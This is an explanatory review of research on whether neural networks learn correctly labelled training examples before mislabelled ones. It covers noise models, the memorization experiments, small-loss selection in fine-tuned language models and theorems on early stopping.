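# Do networks learn correctly labelled examples first? The assumption behind small-loss sample selection

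## What does it mean to say that a network learns clean examples first?

Small-loss sample selection is a way of training a neural network on data in which some labels are wrong. It ranks the training examples by how well the network currently fits them, keeps those that fit well and leaves out the rest, on the assumption that a badly fitted example probably has a wrong label. Early stopping is a simpler method that ends training before the network has fitted all the labels. Both methods rely on the observation that a network's predictions often match the correct labels in its training data before they match the wrong ones.

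Wrong labels are common because careful labelling is expensive. Many datasets get their labels from crowd workers or from the text around pictures online. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that the share of wrong labels in real datasets ranges from 8 to 38.5 per cent.

### Labels, loss and training

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its training set consists of examples, each of them an input (a photograph, say) with a label that names a class. For every input the network outputs a probability for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The loss of an example measures how far the output is from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example is

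$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{given label}),$$

where p is the probability that the network puts on the label in the training set. Take a photograph with the label "dog". If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives "dog" only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, some twenty times as much.

The true answer does not appear in this formula. Suppose a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog" and 0.1 to "cat". The prediction is right, but the loss is still 2.30. A high loss means that the network gave the label a low probability, and either the prediction or the label could be wrong.

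Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The computer works out in which direction to nudge each of the network's parameters so that the loss falls, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,(\text{average loss on the batch}),$$

with θ for the parameters and η for the step size. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training may run for hundreds of them.

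An untrained network with ten classes assigns each class a probability of roughly 0.1, so every example has a loss near 2.3, whether its label is clean or wrong. By the end of training, a large network can fit the entire training set whatever the share of wrong labels, as Song and colleagues note from earlier experiments, and every loss is then low. Loss can only help to separate clean examples from mislabelled ones between these two stages.

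### Kinds of wrong label

A clean label agrees with the true answer and a wrong label does not; a clean example is one with a clean label. The noise rate, ε, is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. Two datasets with the same ε can still be very different to learn from, because it also matters where the wrong labels go. A transition matrix records this. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example whose true class is i carries the label j. With three classes, the two standard cases are

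$$T_{\text{symmetric}}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon/2 & \varepsilon/2\\ \varepsilon/2 & 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon/2\\ \varepsilon/2 & \varepsilon/2 & 1-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{pair-flip}}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon & 0\\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & 0 & 1-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}.$$

At ε = 0.4, symmetric and pair-flip noise both leave 60 per cent of each class with a clean label. Symmetric noise splits the other 40 per cent evenly between the two remaining classes, while pair-flip noise sends all of it to one class. Pair-flip noise models labellers who confuse one class with a similar one, and it is much harder to deal with. In a five-class example from *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), the clean label leads each wrong label by 37.5 percentage points (50 against 12.5) under 50 per cent symmetric noise, but by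 only 10 points under 45 per cent pair-flip noise. When pair-flip noise exceeds 50 per cent, the wrong label is more common than the clean one, and no method can recover the true labels without a further assumption.

*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of symmetric noise. One always picks a different class from the true one, while the other picks among all classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a nominal noise rate of 50 per cent under the second kind makes only 45 per cent of the labels wrong.

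A transition matrix treats all members of a class alike, so every dog has the same chance of being labelled "cat". Real labellers rarely make mistakes so evenly. Someone typing in handwritten numbers will read most sevens correctly but have trouble with hurried ones whose top stroke has almost disappeared. This is instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the input itself. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that items near a class boundary can have very similar features yet belong to different classes, so even an expert finds them hard to place.

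Systematic errors are more predictable still, because they follow a rule. A tired examiner might pass every answer longer than a page, so the wrong labels are predictable from an answer's length. Length is then a cue, an input feature that predicts when the labeller errs. A hurried seven is only more likely than usual to be mislabelled, whereas this examiner always passes a long answer. Automatic labelling is prone to systematic errors. Diochnos points out that hand-written labelling rules may be systematically biased, and that labels from a previously trained model may be wrong more than half the time on some part of the inputs.

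### The memorized and the retained fraction

To follow what happens to the wrong labels during training, researchers need more than overall accuracy. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, looked at the wrongly labelled examples separately and sorted them by what the network predicted. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, turn this sorting into two quantities:

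- M, the memorized fraction: the share of wrongly labelled examples for which the network predicts the wrong label in the training set.
- R, the retained fraction: the share of wrongly labelled examples for which the network predicts the true label in spite of the one it was given.

With two classes, M and R add up to one. With more classes, some examples count towards neither, because the network predicts a class that is neither the true one nor the given one. Measuring M and R requires the true labels, so it is only possible in experiments where the researchers added the label errors themselves or paid to have the data carefully labelled a second time.

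For example, Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after replacing 40 per cent of the labels with random wrong ones. After five epochs, R was about 0.96 and M was at most 0.03, so the network predicted the true label for nearly all the mislabelled examples. After 200 epochs, M was 0.98.

The name "memorized fraction" is slightly misleading, because M counts all agreement with wrong labels, whatever the cause. Strictly, a network memorizes a label when it fits that label even though no pattern shared with other examples would predict it. When Baygorrea and Gomes used pair-flip noise at 40 per cent, M was already 0.21 after one epoch. They would expect 0.19 from a network whose predictions were unrelated to which particular examples were mislabelled. The network was predicting the neighbouring class for part of each class. Similarly,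 a network that had learned the examiner's preference for long answers would have a high M and might have memorized nothing.

### Three claims that travel together

The sentence "networks learn clean examples first" can stand for any of three claims.

One claim is that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they learn the exceptions. It goes back to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which compared training on real images with training on random labels or random inputs. This claim is not about correctness, since a simple and widespread pattern can still be false.

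Another is that networks fit clean labels before wrong ones. Liu and colleagues describe an "early learning" phase, in which the network fits the clean labels, and a later phase, in which it memorizes the wrong ones. Of the two fractions, R rises first and M overtakes it later.

Another claim is that an example with a low loss probably has a clean label. This is the one practitioners can use, because they can see an example's loss but not whether its label is clean. Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, uses it by having two networks pick low-loss examples for each other.

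The clean-first assumption combines claims about order and loss. It holds that the network fits clean labels before wrong ones, so low loss early in training indicates a clean label. It often also includes the claim that networks learn simple patterns first. Han and colleagues write of "clean (easy) instances" as if the two adjectives meant the same thing, and cite Arpit and colleagues for the view that networks learn clean data first. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, likewise summarize the memorization work as showing that networks "first fit correct labels". This is a reasonable inference from experiments with random labels, rather than a direct report of their results.

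Gui and colleagues also prove a version of the claim about loss. They assume noise that depends only on the true class, and consider the ideal network, the one with the lowest expected cross-entropy on the noisy data. For an input of true class i, that network outputs row i of the transition matrix, which contains the probability that class i receives each label. If a real dog and a cat are both labelled "dog", the loss on each is minus the logarithm of the probability that its true class gets that label. With three classes, symmetric noise and ε = 0.4, the loss is 0.51 for the dog and 1.61 for the cat. Under pair-flip noise that labels some cats "dog", the dog's loss is still 0.51 but the cat's is only 0.92. The clean example has the lower loss whenever each diagonal entry of the matrix is the largest in its row and its column.

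This argument does not involve time. The order of learning matters because a real network has a finite training set and will memorize it if training continues, so it can be close to the ideal only for a while. The guarantee also covers only examples with the same given label, and it does not hold when the noise depends on the input.

Even with artificial noise, the difference in loss between clean and wrong labels may be too small to sort by. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a small classifier on top of fixed features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. The loss distributions for clean and wrong labels were measurably different but overlapped by 53 to 61 per cent, so more than half of the examples could not be identified as clean or wrong by loss alone.

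### What the step from patterns to order needs

If networks learn simple shared patterns first, they fit clean labels first only when the clean labels follow those patterns and the wrong labels do not.

Under symmetric noise, chance decides which examples get a wrong label and which class that label names. No feature of the input can predict the wrong label, so the network has to memorize each one separately. How well clean labels follow patterns shared across examples depends on the task. A penguin labelled "bird" is a clean example but also an exception, and a network may well fit it late.

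In some tasks, nearly all the clean labels are hard to learn. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The clean labels follow an exact rule, but networks are slow to learn it, and until they do, clean labels are presumably about as hard to fit as random ones. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the random wrong labels slightly faster than the clean ones.

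Liu and Lu saw the same early reversal on MNIST, which is harder to reconcile with the premise because digits do have simple patterns. Their explanation is that when every update uses the whole training set, each wrong label can influence the update more than each clean one. So the premise may not be quite sufficient under every training procedure, though the gap they found was small and appeared only at the start of training.

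The more troubling case is when clean labels and wrong labels are both easy to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compares labels from a weaker model with labels that have the same error rate but randomly placed errors. Students trained on the weaker model's labels often went on to learn its errors, while students trained on the labels with random errors often did not learn those errors.

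The examiner who passes long answers is an extreme version of this. Length is a simple feature, visible in every example, and a network can use it to fit the wrong labels without memorizing any of them. Networks may still learn simple patterns first, but when the wrong labels have a simple pattern of their own, that tendency doesn't determine whether the network learns the truth first, the labeller's rule first, or both together.

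## What did the memorization experiments show?

The earliest of these experiments were about capacity, not wrong labels. Large networks often do well on new data even when they have more parameters than training examples. One possible explanation is that gradient descent can only reach fairly simple solutions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing the label of every training image with a random one, which left no pattern connecting images to labels. The networks and training settings stayed the same, and the test was whether the networks could still fit the data.

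The experiments showed that networks can memorize randomly assigned labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, a network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 per cent training accuracy on both the true labels and random ones. Its accuracy on new photographs was 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

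Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input values each. Their CIFAR-10 images were 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so d was 2,352 and about 102,000 weights would have been enough. Their networks had more than ten times as many. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent found such weights in the experiments.

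Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. The loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. Networks began fitting images of random pixels sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs from the same category resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them arbitrary different labels.

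In another series of experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label, with probability p, with a class drawn at random. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p but took longer as p rose, and their error on new images rose steadily towards the 90 per cent expected from guessing. At intermediate values of p, the networks therefore learned something true about the images and also fitted the wrong labels. The results don't show which came first, because the researchers measured the error after training had converged and did not track clean and mislabelled examples separately.

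### Easy examples and hard ones

Arpit and colleagues asked whether networks fit real data the same way they fit noise. If a network simply stored one example after another, all examples should be about equally hard to fit. To test this, they trained a network for one epoch, noted which of 1,000 examples it then classified correctly, and repeated this 100 times with new starting weights and a new order of examples. They did this for real data, real images with random labels, and random inputs.

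On real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong across runs. With random inputs, examples differed in how often the network got them right by about as much as expected from chance. If every example had a 30 per cent chance of being right, most would be right in 21 to 39 of 100 runs, and practically none would be right in 90. With random labels on real images, the differences were much smaller than on real data but larger than expected from chance. Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that the network still used some shared patterns, perhaps because some similar images happened to get the same label.

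The real data had their original labels, so most of the examples the network kept getting wrong were presumably labelled correctly. A correctly labelled example can have a high loss after one epoch just because its image is unusual.

Arpit and colleagues also measured each training example's influence on the rest of training by computing how strongly a small change to the example would alter the average loss some updates later. For real digits, only part of the training set had a strong influence, whereas for random data nearly every example did. This would be expected if real examples are largely redundant, since a network that has learned the shape of a seven from some sevens gains little from the next one.

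Networks also take longer to fit noisy data. Arpit and colleagues replaced various shares of the inputs with random values and counted the epochs a network needed to reach 100 per cent training accuracy. Noisier datasets took longer, and adding more examples lengthened training much more for noisy data than for real data. Extra real examples share patterns with those already in the dataset, whereas the network has to memorize each extra noisy example. This experiment tested meaningless inputs rather than wrong labels, but Zhang and colleagues saw training slow down with wrong labels too as p rose.

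### The critical sample ratio

To show that networks learn simple things first, Arpit and colleagues measured how simple a partly trained network is by how many images lie close to the boundaries between its classes. A network that has learned a few broad patterns divides the space of possible images into large regions, so most images lie far from any boundary. If it memorizes many individual exceptions, it must form small regions around them, which leaves more images close to a boundary.

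They call an image x a critical sample if a tiny change to it is enough to change the predicted class. Formally, there must be another image x̂ such that

$$\max_j |x_j-\hat{x}_j|\le r \quad\text{and}\quad \text{predicted class}(\hat{x})\neq\text{predicted class}(x),$$

where j runs over the pixels. They set r to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, far too little for a person to notice. The critical sample ratio is the share of images in a set that are critical. The true label plays no part in it, so a network can have a low ratio and still be wrong about most images.

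It is impossible to check every x̂ within the permitted range, so the method searches for one that changes the predicted class. It starts from x and works out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise a given output of the network. It shifts every pixel a small step in that direction, adds some random noise to keep the search from getting stuck, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than r. If the predicted class has changed, x is critical. If not, the search takes another step, up to a fixed number of steps. The search can miss an x̂ that exists, so the measured ratio is, if anything, too low.

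Arpit and colleagues computed the ratio on validation images. Training images would have been misleading, because training keeps moving the decision boundaries away from them even after the network classifies them correctly. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rose gradually and then levelled off for both real data and noise, but it was much higher for noise. So the networks moved from simpler to more complex solutions in every case, and noise required more complex solutions than real data.

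The experiment closest to ordinary label noise used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 to 80 per cent of the training labels randomized. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high. As the network fit the rest of the training set, validation accuracy fell and the critical sample ratio rose steeply. Arpit and colleagues conclude that the network first learns "the simple and general patterns of the real data" and fits the noise afterwards.

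That conclusion seems right for these data, but it is inferred from two curves, one for the whole training set and one for the validation set. The researchers did not report training accuracy separately for clean and mislabelled examples, or sort a mixed training set by loss to see whether the low-loss examples were clean. Later papers nonetheless credit them with the small-loss rule itself. *ChronoSelect* (2025), which proposes another method for learning from noisy labels, cites them for the principle that examples with a consistently small loss are very likely to have correct labels.

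The choice of noise matters even more. All of these experiments used random labels or random inputs. None of the wrong labels followed a rule, like the examiner's preference for long answers, that a network could have learned from the input, so the results give no reason to expect a network to learn such systematic errors late.

The experiments also showed that some training settings hinder memorization more than learning. The most effective was dropout, which randomly switches off units of the network during training. With enough dropout, a network fitted far fewer random labels, while its best validation accuracy on real data hardly changed. But networks can still memorize with dropout. The ImageNet network of Zhang and colleagues fitted 91 per cent of its random labels even with dropout and a penalty on large weights.

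### Following clean and wrong labels separately

In 2026, Baygorrea and Gomes measured what the earlier work had inferred. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units (about 670,000 parameters) on MNIST for 200 epochs, in batches of 256 images. The label noise was symmetric, and a wrong label always differed from the true class. The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise rate. As before, R is the fraction of mislabelled examples that were retained, and M is the fraction that were memorized.

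| Noise rate | R at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (epoch) | Epoch at which M reaches 0.1 | Epoch at which M reaches 0.5 | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.963 | 97.3% (5.6) | 11.0 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.957 | 96.5% (4.9) | 12.0 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.938 | 94.8% (4.1) | 11.8 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.828 | 86.3% (3.1) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, M was at most 0.03 at every noise rate. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization began only at about epochs 10 to 12, so for several epochs the network had learned the digits but memorized almost none of the errors. The network could learn the digits even at a noise rate of 0.8, when four labels in five were wrong, because the wrong labels were spread over nine classes. Each wrong class had about 9 per cent of the labels for a given digit, while the true class had 20 per cent.

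Baygorrea and Gomes also tested the claim about loss directly. They averaged each example's loss over the first ten epochs and measured how often a randomly chosen mislabelled example had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The mislabelled example had the higher loss 99.9 per cent of the time at noise rates of 0.2 and 0.4, and 97.7 per cent at 0.8. When they averaged over the first 50 epochs, which include much of the memorization, the figure was still 99.8 per cent at a noise rate of 0.2 but only 72.2 per cent at 0.8.

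This is among the strongest evidence for the clean-first assumption, but the setting was very favourable. Most handwritten digits are easy to recognize, and the two groups were far better separated than in the DINOv2 experiment, where their losses overlapped by more than half. The results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and with several other training procedures, but all of these tests used the same small network and artificial noise.

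One of their control experiments shows how easily wrong labels can carry information. They gave every training image a label drawn at random from the nine wrong classes. Test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because the network had learned which class never appears as the label for a given digit shape. When the random labels could also be the true class, that regularity disappeared and test accuracy was 10.1 per cent.

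### When the wrong labels all go to one class

Under pair-flip noise, every mislabelled three is labelled as a four. The mislabelled threes are still chosen at random, so the network can learn from an image which wrong label it would usually get, but not whether it has been mislabelled.

Baygorrea and Gomes tested this noise at rates from 0.1 to 0.4. After one epoch, M was only 0.008 at the lowest rate and 0.21 at the highest. The higher value came almost entirely from the network's tendency to predict the neighbouring class, not from memorization.

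To separate the two effects, Baygorrea and Gomes corrected M for the value it would have if predictions were unrelated to which images were mislabelled:

$$\kappa=\frac{M-M_{\text{chance}}}{1-M_{\text{chance}}}.$$

For pair-flip noise at a rate of 0.4, the corrected measure is (0.210 − 0.194)/(1 − 0.194), or about 0.02. By this measure, memorization passed 10 per cent at about epoch 7, compared with epoch 12 under symmetric noise at the same rate. At lower pair-flip rates, it passed 10 per cent at epochs 9 to 10. Without the correction, memorization at the 0.4 pair-flip rate would have appeared to pass 10 per cent at epoch 1.8.

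Under pair-flip noise, the network still learned individual wrong labels late, although somewhat earlier than under symmetric noise. Test accuracy again peaked early, and by the last epoch it had dropped by about 18 percentage points on average. At a noise rate of 0.4, however, the network briefly learned the error as if it were a general rule for part of the data. This is worse for small-loss selection than a few memorized examples, because when the network predicts the next class, clean images get a high loss and mislabelled ones get a low loss. The effect was temporary here because the true class was still the most common label at 40 per cent noise. The experiment did not include errors that depend on the image itself.

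### Fine-tuned language models

The networks in these experiments started from random weights. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. It isn't obvious that such a model would also learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones.

Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to sort questions into types. They used the TREC dataset, with pair-flip noise in 20 per cent of the labels, and trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The model fitted the clean labels first and then gradually fitted the wrong ones.

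Older work on BERT, a smaller language model, suggests the same. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Tänzer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to find names in text, using data with some wrong labels, and distinguished three phases, which they called fitting, settling and memorization.

However, Yuan and colleagues also tested small-loss selection in the same setting, and it did about as well as picking examples at random. They split the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group and measured label precision, the share of the low-loss group that was correctly labelled. At a pair-flip rate of 20 per cent, label precision was 81.5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for random selection. At a rate of 40 per cent, it was 59.4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent. The results were almost the same with symmetric noise and in a task of classifying film reviews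 as positive or negative.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor selection to a feedback loop. The model's losses determine which examples it trains on next, and training on those examples changes the losses, so early selection mistakes persist. A pretrained model may also move from fitting clean labels to fitting wrong ones so quickly that the losses are informative only briefly. Yuan and colleagues were comparing small-loss selection with their own method, and more careful tuning of small-loss selection might have improved its results. Still, selection was close to worthless even though the model learned clean examples first, as expected, so evidence that language models learn in this order is not yet evidence that low loss marks a clean label.

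*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* fine-tuned three models to tell positive from negative reviews after flipping some of the labels at random. With 20 per cent flipped, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. With 40 per cent flipped, GPT-2 fell from 91.3 to 75.5 per cent, Llama-2 7B from 94.1 to 85.1, and Qwen2 0.5B from 94.4 to 57.7. The models tolerated moderate random noise much better than heavy noise, but these figures come from the end of training, so they can't show whether the models learned the correctly labelled examples first. The figures are also rather erratic, since Llama-2 did slightly better with 30 per cent of labels flipped than with none.

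*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives the clearest case in a language model. It describes models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By training step 4,000, the models gave the true answer to nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although the training data never contained it. They began to reproduce the wrong answers only later. By the end, they had memorized nearly all of the wrong answers and still did almost perfectly on new sums. Memorization therefore did not damage what the models had learned, unlike in the MNIST network, whose test accuracy fell as M rose.

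### When the wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu saw the opposite order in a remainder task, a form of modular arithmetic, where networks learned the wrong labels ahead of the correct ones in the first epochs. They trained two-layer networks on half of the task's only 12,769 possible questions, with symmetric noise, and used the whole training set for every update. The wrong labels were ahead with several optimizers, the algorithms that turn a gradient into an update, and the gap was larger when the noise rate was lower.

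Their explanation starts from the gradient. Let g_c be the gradient of the total loss on the clean examples and g_w that on the mislabelled ones, and let n_c and n_w be the numbers of examples. One small update against the combined gradient g_c + g_w lowers the loss per example, up to the step size, by

$$s_c=\frac{\lVert g_c\rVert^2+g_c\cdot g_w}{n_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_w=\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2+g_c\cdot g_w}{n_w}$$

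for the two groups. Liu and Lu observed that g_c · g_w was negative at the start of training, so the two groups pulled partly against each other, but that both rates were positive. They argue that because the mislabelled group is small, each of its members can get a stronger push.

Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the negative term is also divided by the smaller number, which counts against the wrong labels. Suppose there are 80 clean and 20 mislabelled examples, with ‖g_c‖² = 100 and g_c · g_w = −10. The clean rate is then 90/80, or about 1.1. If ‖g_w‖² is 25, the same per example as for the clean group, the wrong rate is only 15/20 = 0.75. If ‖g_w‖² is 40, the wrong rate is 30/20 = 1.5, which is higher than the clean rate. So the wrong labels lead only if ‖g_w‖² per mislabelled example is larger than ‖g_c‖² per clean example. On a task with easy patterns, one would expect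 it to be smaller, because clean examples push the weights in similar directions while random errors partly cancel out.

The MNIST result, which Liu and Lu offer as a sign that the effect is more general, is weaker evidence than it appears, because the effect had reversed by the second update. With 5 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy after the first epoch was 10.87 per cent on the wrong labels and 2.86 per cent on the clean ones. Each update used the whole training set, so that epoch was a single update. After the second update, accuracy was 6.47 per cent on the wrong labels and 46.29 per cent on the clean ones.

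The chance correction used for pair-flip noise also applies here. If the network predicts the true class for 2.86 per cent of images, it predicts a wrong class for the other 97.14 per cent. A randomly drawn wrong label matches a wrong prediction one time in nine, so chance alone would give an accuracy of 10.8 per cent on the wrong labels, almost exactly what Liu and Lu measured. The same calculation gives 6.0 per cent for the second update, also close to the measured value, and the agreement is equally good at a noise rate of 20 per cent. This assumes that the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes, as in the arithmetic task. If so, the network had hardly begun to fit the wrong labels, and its accuracy was higher on them than on the correct labels only because its first predictions were worse than guessing.

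Liu and Lu limit the claim to the very beginning of full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset. With small batches, each update contains different mislabelled examples, and a change that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch generally does not help with those in the next, so they expect the lead to shrink or disappear. Baygorrea and Gomes's small-batch runs on MNIST are consistent with this. After one epoch with symmetric noise at a rate of 0.4, M was 0.008, against a chance level of 0.006. But an epoch took about 235 updates, so a reversal that lasted only a few updates would not have shown up.

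In the modular arithmetic task, the networks fit the wrong labels early. They reached 100 per cent training accuracy quickly, while accuracy on new questions improved substantially only much later. The more serious problem is that they had evidently memorized the clean answers too, before they found the rule that connects them. During that stretch every training example had a low loss, so loss did not distinguish clean answers from wrong ones.

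## Why would clean labels be fitted first, and when does stopping early help?

Each training example changes a network's weights to fit its label, whether or not the label is correct. The usual explanation for why clean labels are fitted first is that correctly labelled examples change the weights in largely similar directions, while the changes from random errors mostly cancel. Correct labels therefore account for most of the total change, even though each one has no larger effect than a wrong label.

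### Why correct labels add up

Liu and colleagues write the gradient of the cross-entropy as

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i\,(p_i-y_i),$$

where p_i lists the network's probabilities for example i, y_i has a 1 for the given class and a 0 for every other class, and J_i describes how each weight affects the class scores for that input. At the start p_i is much the same for every input, so all examples push about equally hard. Two photographs of dogs have similar J_i, so if both have the label "dog", they change the weights in similar ways and their effects add up. If a few other dogs have the labels "ship", "frog" and "truck", their pushes go in different directions and none of them builds up.

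With two classes, the effect is easy to calculate. Let the true label y be +1 or −1, and let ỹ be the label in the training set. The network's score is s = w · φ(x), where φ(x) stands for the features of the input, and a positive score means class +1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−ỹs)). At the start s is about 0, and each example moves the weights in the direction ½ỹφ(x). If chance flips each label with probability ε, whatever the input, then

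$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\mid x]=(1-\varepsilon)\,y+\varepsilon\,(-y)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,y.$$

The average step is therefore 1 − 2ε times the step that clean labels would produce. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, and at ε = 0.45 it is 0.1. Below ε = 0.5, the noise weakens the shared signal but does not reverse it. At ε = 0.5 the signal vanishes, and above that it reverses.

This is only an average, so heavy noise requires a lot of data. At ε = 0.45, wrong labels outnumber clean ones in about one in seven samples of 100, but in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 1,000.

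For symmetric noise with C classes, the same calculation gives a factor of 1 − Cε/(C − 1). With ten classes and ε = 0.8, as in the noisiest MNIST runs, the factor is 0.11.

Training steps that fit the clean examples also change the network's predictions on the mislabelled ones. A dog labelled "cat" looks like other dogs, so as the network learns to recognize dogs, it also gives this one a higher probability of being a dog. The effect of its own label is too small to prevent this.

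However, shared patterns can reduce the loss only so far. Suppose a network uses only these patterns and gives every dog the same probability p of being a dog. If 80 dogs have clean labels and 20 have wrong ones, the clean examples push p up with a total strength of 80(1 − p), and the wrong ones push it down with a strength of 20p. The two balance at p = 0.8, which is 1 − ε, the output of the ideal network that Gui and colleagues described. Memorization begins after that, because the loss can fall further only if the network uses peculiarities of individual images, and only an image's own label affects how its peculiarities are fitted. Each mislabelled image now pushes four times as hard as each clean one, because its output is 0.8 away from its label rather than 0.2.

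Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, checked this account on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, with about 40 per cent of the labels wrong. For each image, they measured how well the gradient of the training batches agreed with the gradient that would raise the probability of a given class. Early in training, agreement was highest for the true class, even on mislabelled images, where the labelled class overtook it only later. These results are averages over many images, so the order could have differed for some kinds of image. Pan and colleagues also assume that the true class is the most common label.

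The cancellation depends on the errors being unrelated to the input. If the probability of an error varies with the input, the factor becomes 1 − 2ε(x). For an examiner who passes every long answer, ε(x) is 1 for long answers that deserve to fail, so the factor is −1. These wrong labels all push in the same direction, as clean labels do.

### What the theorems assume

Several theorems make this argument precise, and each has an assumption that keeps the network from predicting the errors early on.

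Liu and colleagues study a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, on inputs drawn from two clouds of points centred on opposite sides of the origin. Each example's true label has a fixed chance of being replaced with a random one. If the clouds are tight enough and there are slightly fewer input dimensions than examples, gradient descent first moves towards the correct boundary, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile, the clean examples' contributions to the gradient shrink and those of the mislabelled examples grow. Eventually the classifier memorizes all the wrong labels. So the two phases are not unique to deep networks. However, the theorem guarantees only some improvement on the mislabelled examples, and it assumes that the label errors don't depend on the inputs.

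*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a stronger result for a network with one hidden layer. It assumes that the inputs form tight clusters and that all members of a cluster have the same true class. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes are at least δ apart. If the fraction of wrong labels in every cluster is at most δ/8, the network predicts the true class of every training example after fairly few steps. For two classes at −1 and 1, this allows 25 per cent wrong labels. For ten evenly spaced classes it allows under 3 per cent, far less than networks tolerate in experiments.

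The theorem holds for any choice of label errors, random or not, as long as they are a small minority in every cluster. The errors are hard to learn because the members of a cluster are nearly identical, so a network needs large weight changes to tell the mislabelled ones apart. Li and colleagues prove that for a network to give outputs that differ by δ to two inputs a distance r apart, its weights must move by an amount that grows roughly as δ/r. The theorem would not apply if a labeller got one whole cluster wrong, because the errors there would be the majority.

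Their proof also explains the difference in speed. Near the starting weights, a network responds almost linearly to small weight changes, and much more strongly in some directions than in others. In a direction where the response has strength σ, each step multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − ησ², where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, ten steps leave 0.1 per cent of the error where σ = 1, but 95 per cent where σ = 0.1. Li and colleagues show that the true classes of whole clusters lie in the strong directions and the label errors in the weak ones. In a network for telling aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, only 10 to 20 directions had a response above a tenth of the strongest.

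These results apply to networks whose weights stay close to their initial values. Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyse a small convolutional network without this restriction. Each input has two patches. One contains a signal that identifies the true class, and the other contains random noise unique to that example. They track how strongly the network has learned the signal, γ, and the noise patch of each example i, ρ_i. For a clean example, the evidence for the assigned label is roughly γ + ρ_i. For a mislabelled example, it is roughly ρ_i − γ, because the signal contradicts the label.

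At the end of the first stage, γ is larger than every ρ_i, so the network predicts the true class for every example. Each clean example therefore has a loss of at most ln 2 (about 0.69) and each mislabelled one a loss of at least ln 2, so small-loss selection would work perfectly at this point. A network stopped here also makes almost no errors on new data. Later in training, ρ_i overtakes γ for a substantial share of the mislabelled examples, and the test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. This bound applies to test inputs that reuse noise patches from the training set.

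Han, Huang and colleagues assume that labels flip with a fixed probability below one half that does not depend on the noise patch. They say their analysis does not cover errors that depend on the input. They also point out that nobody can compute the end of the first stage in practice, and suggest watching validation accuracy instead.

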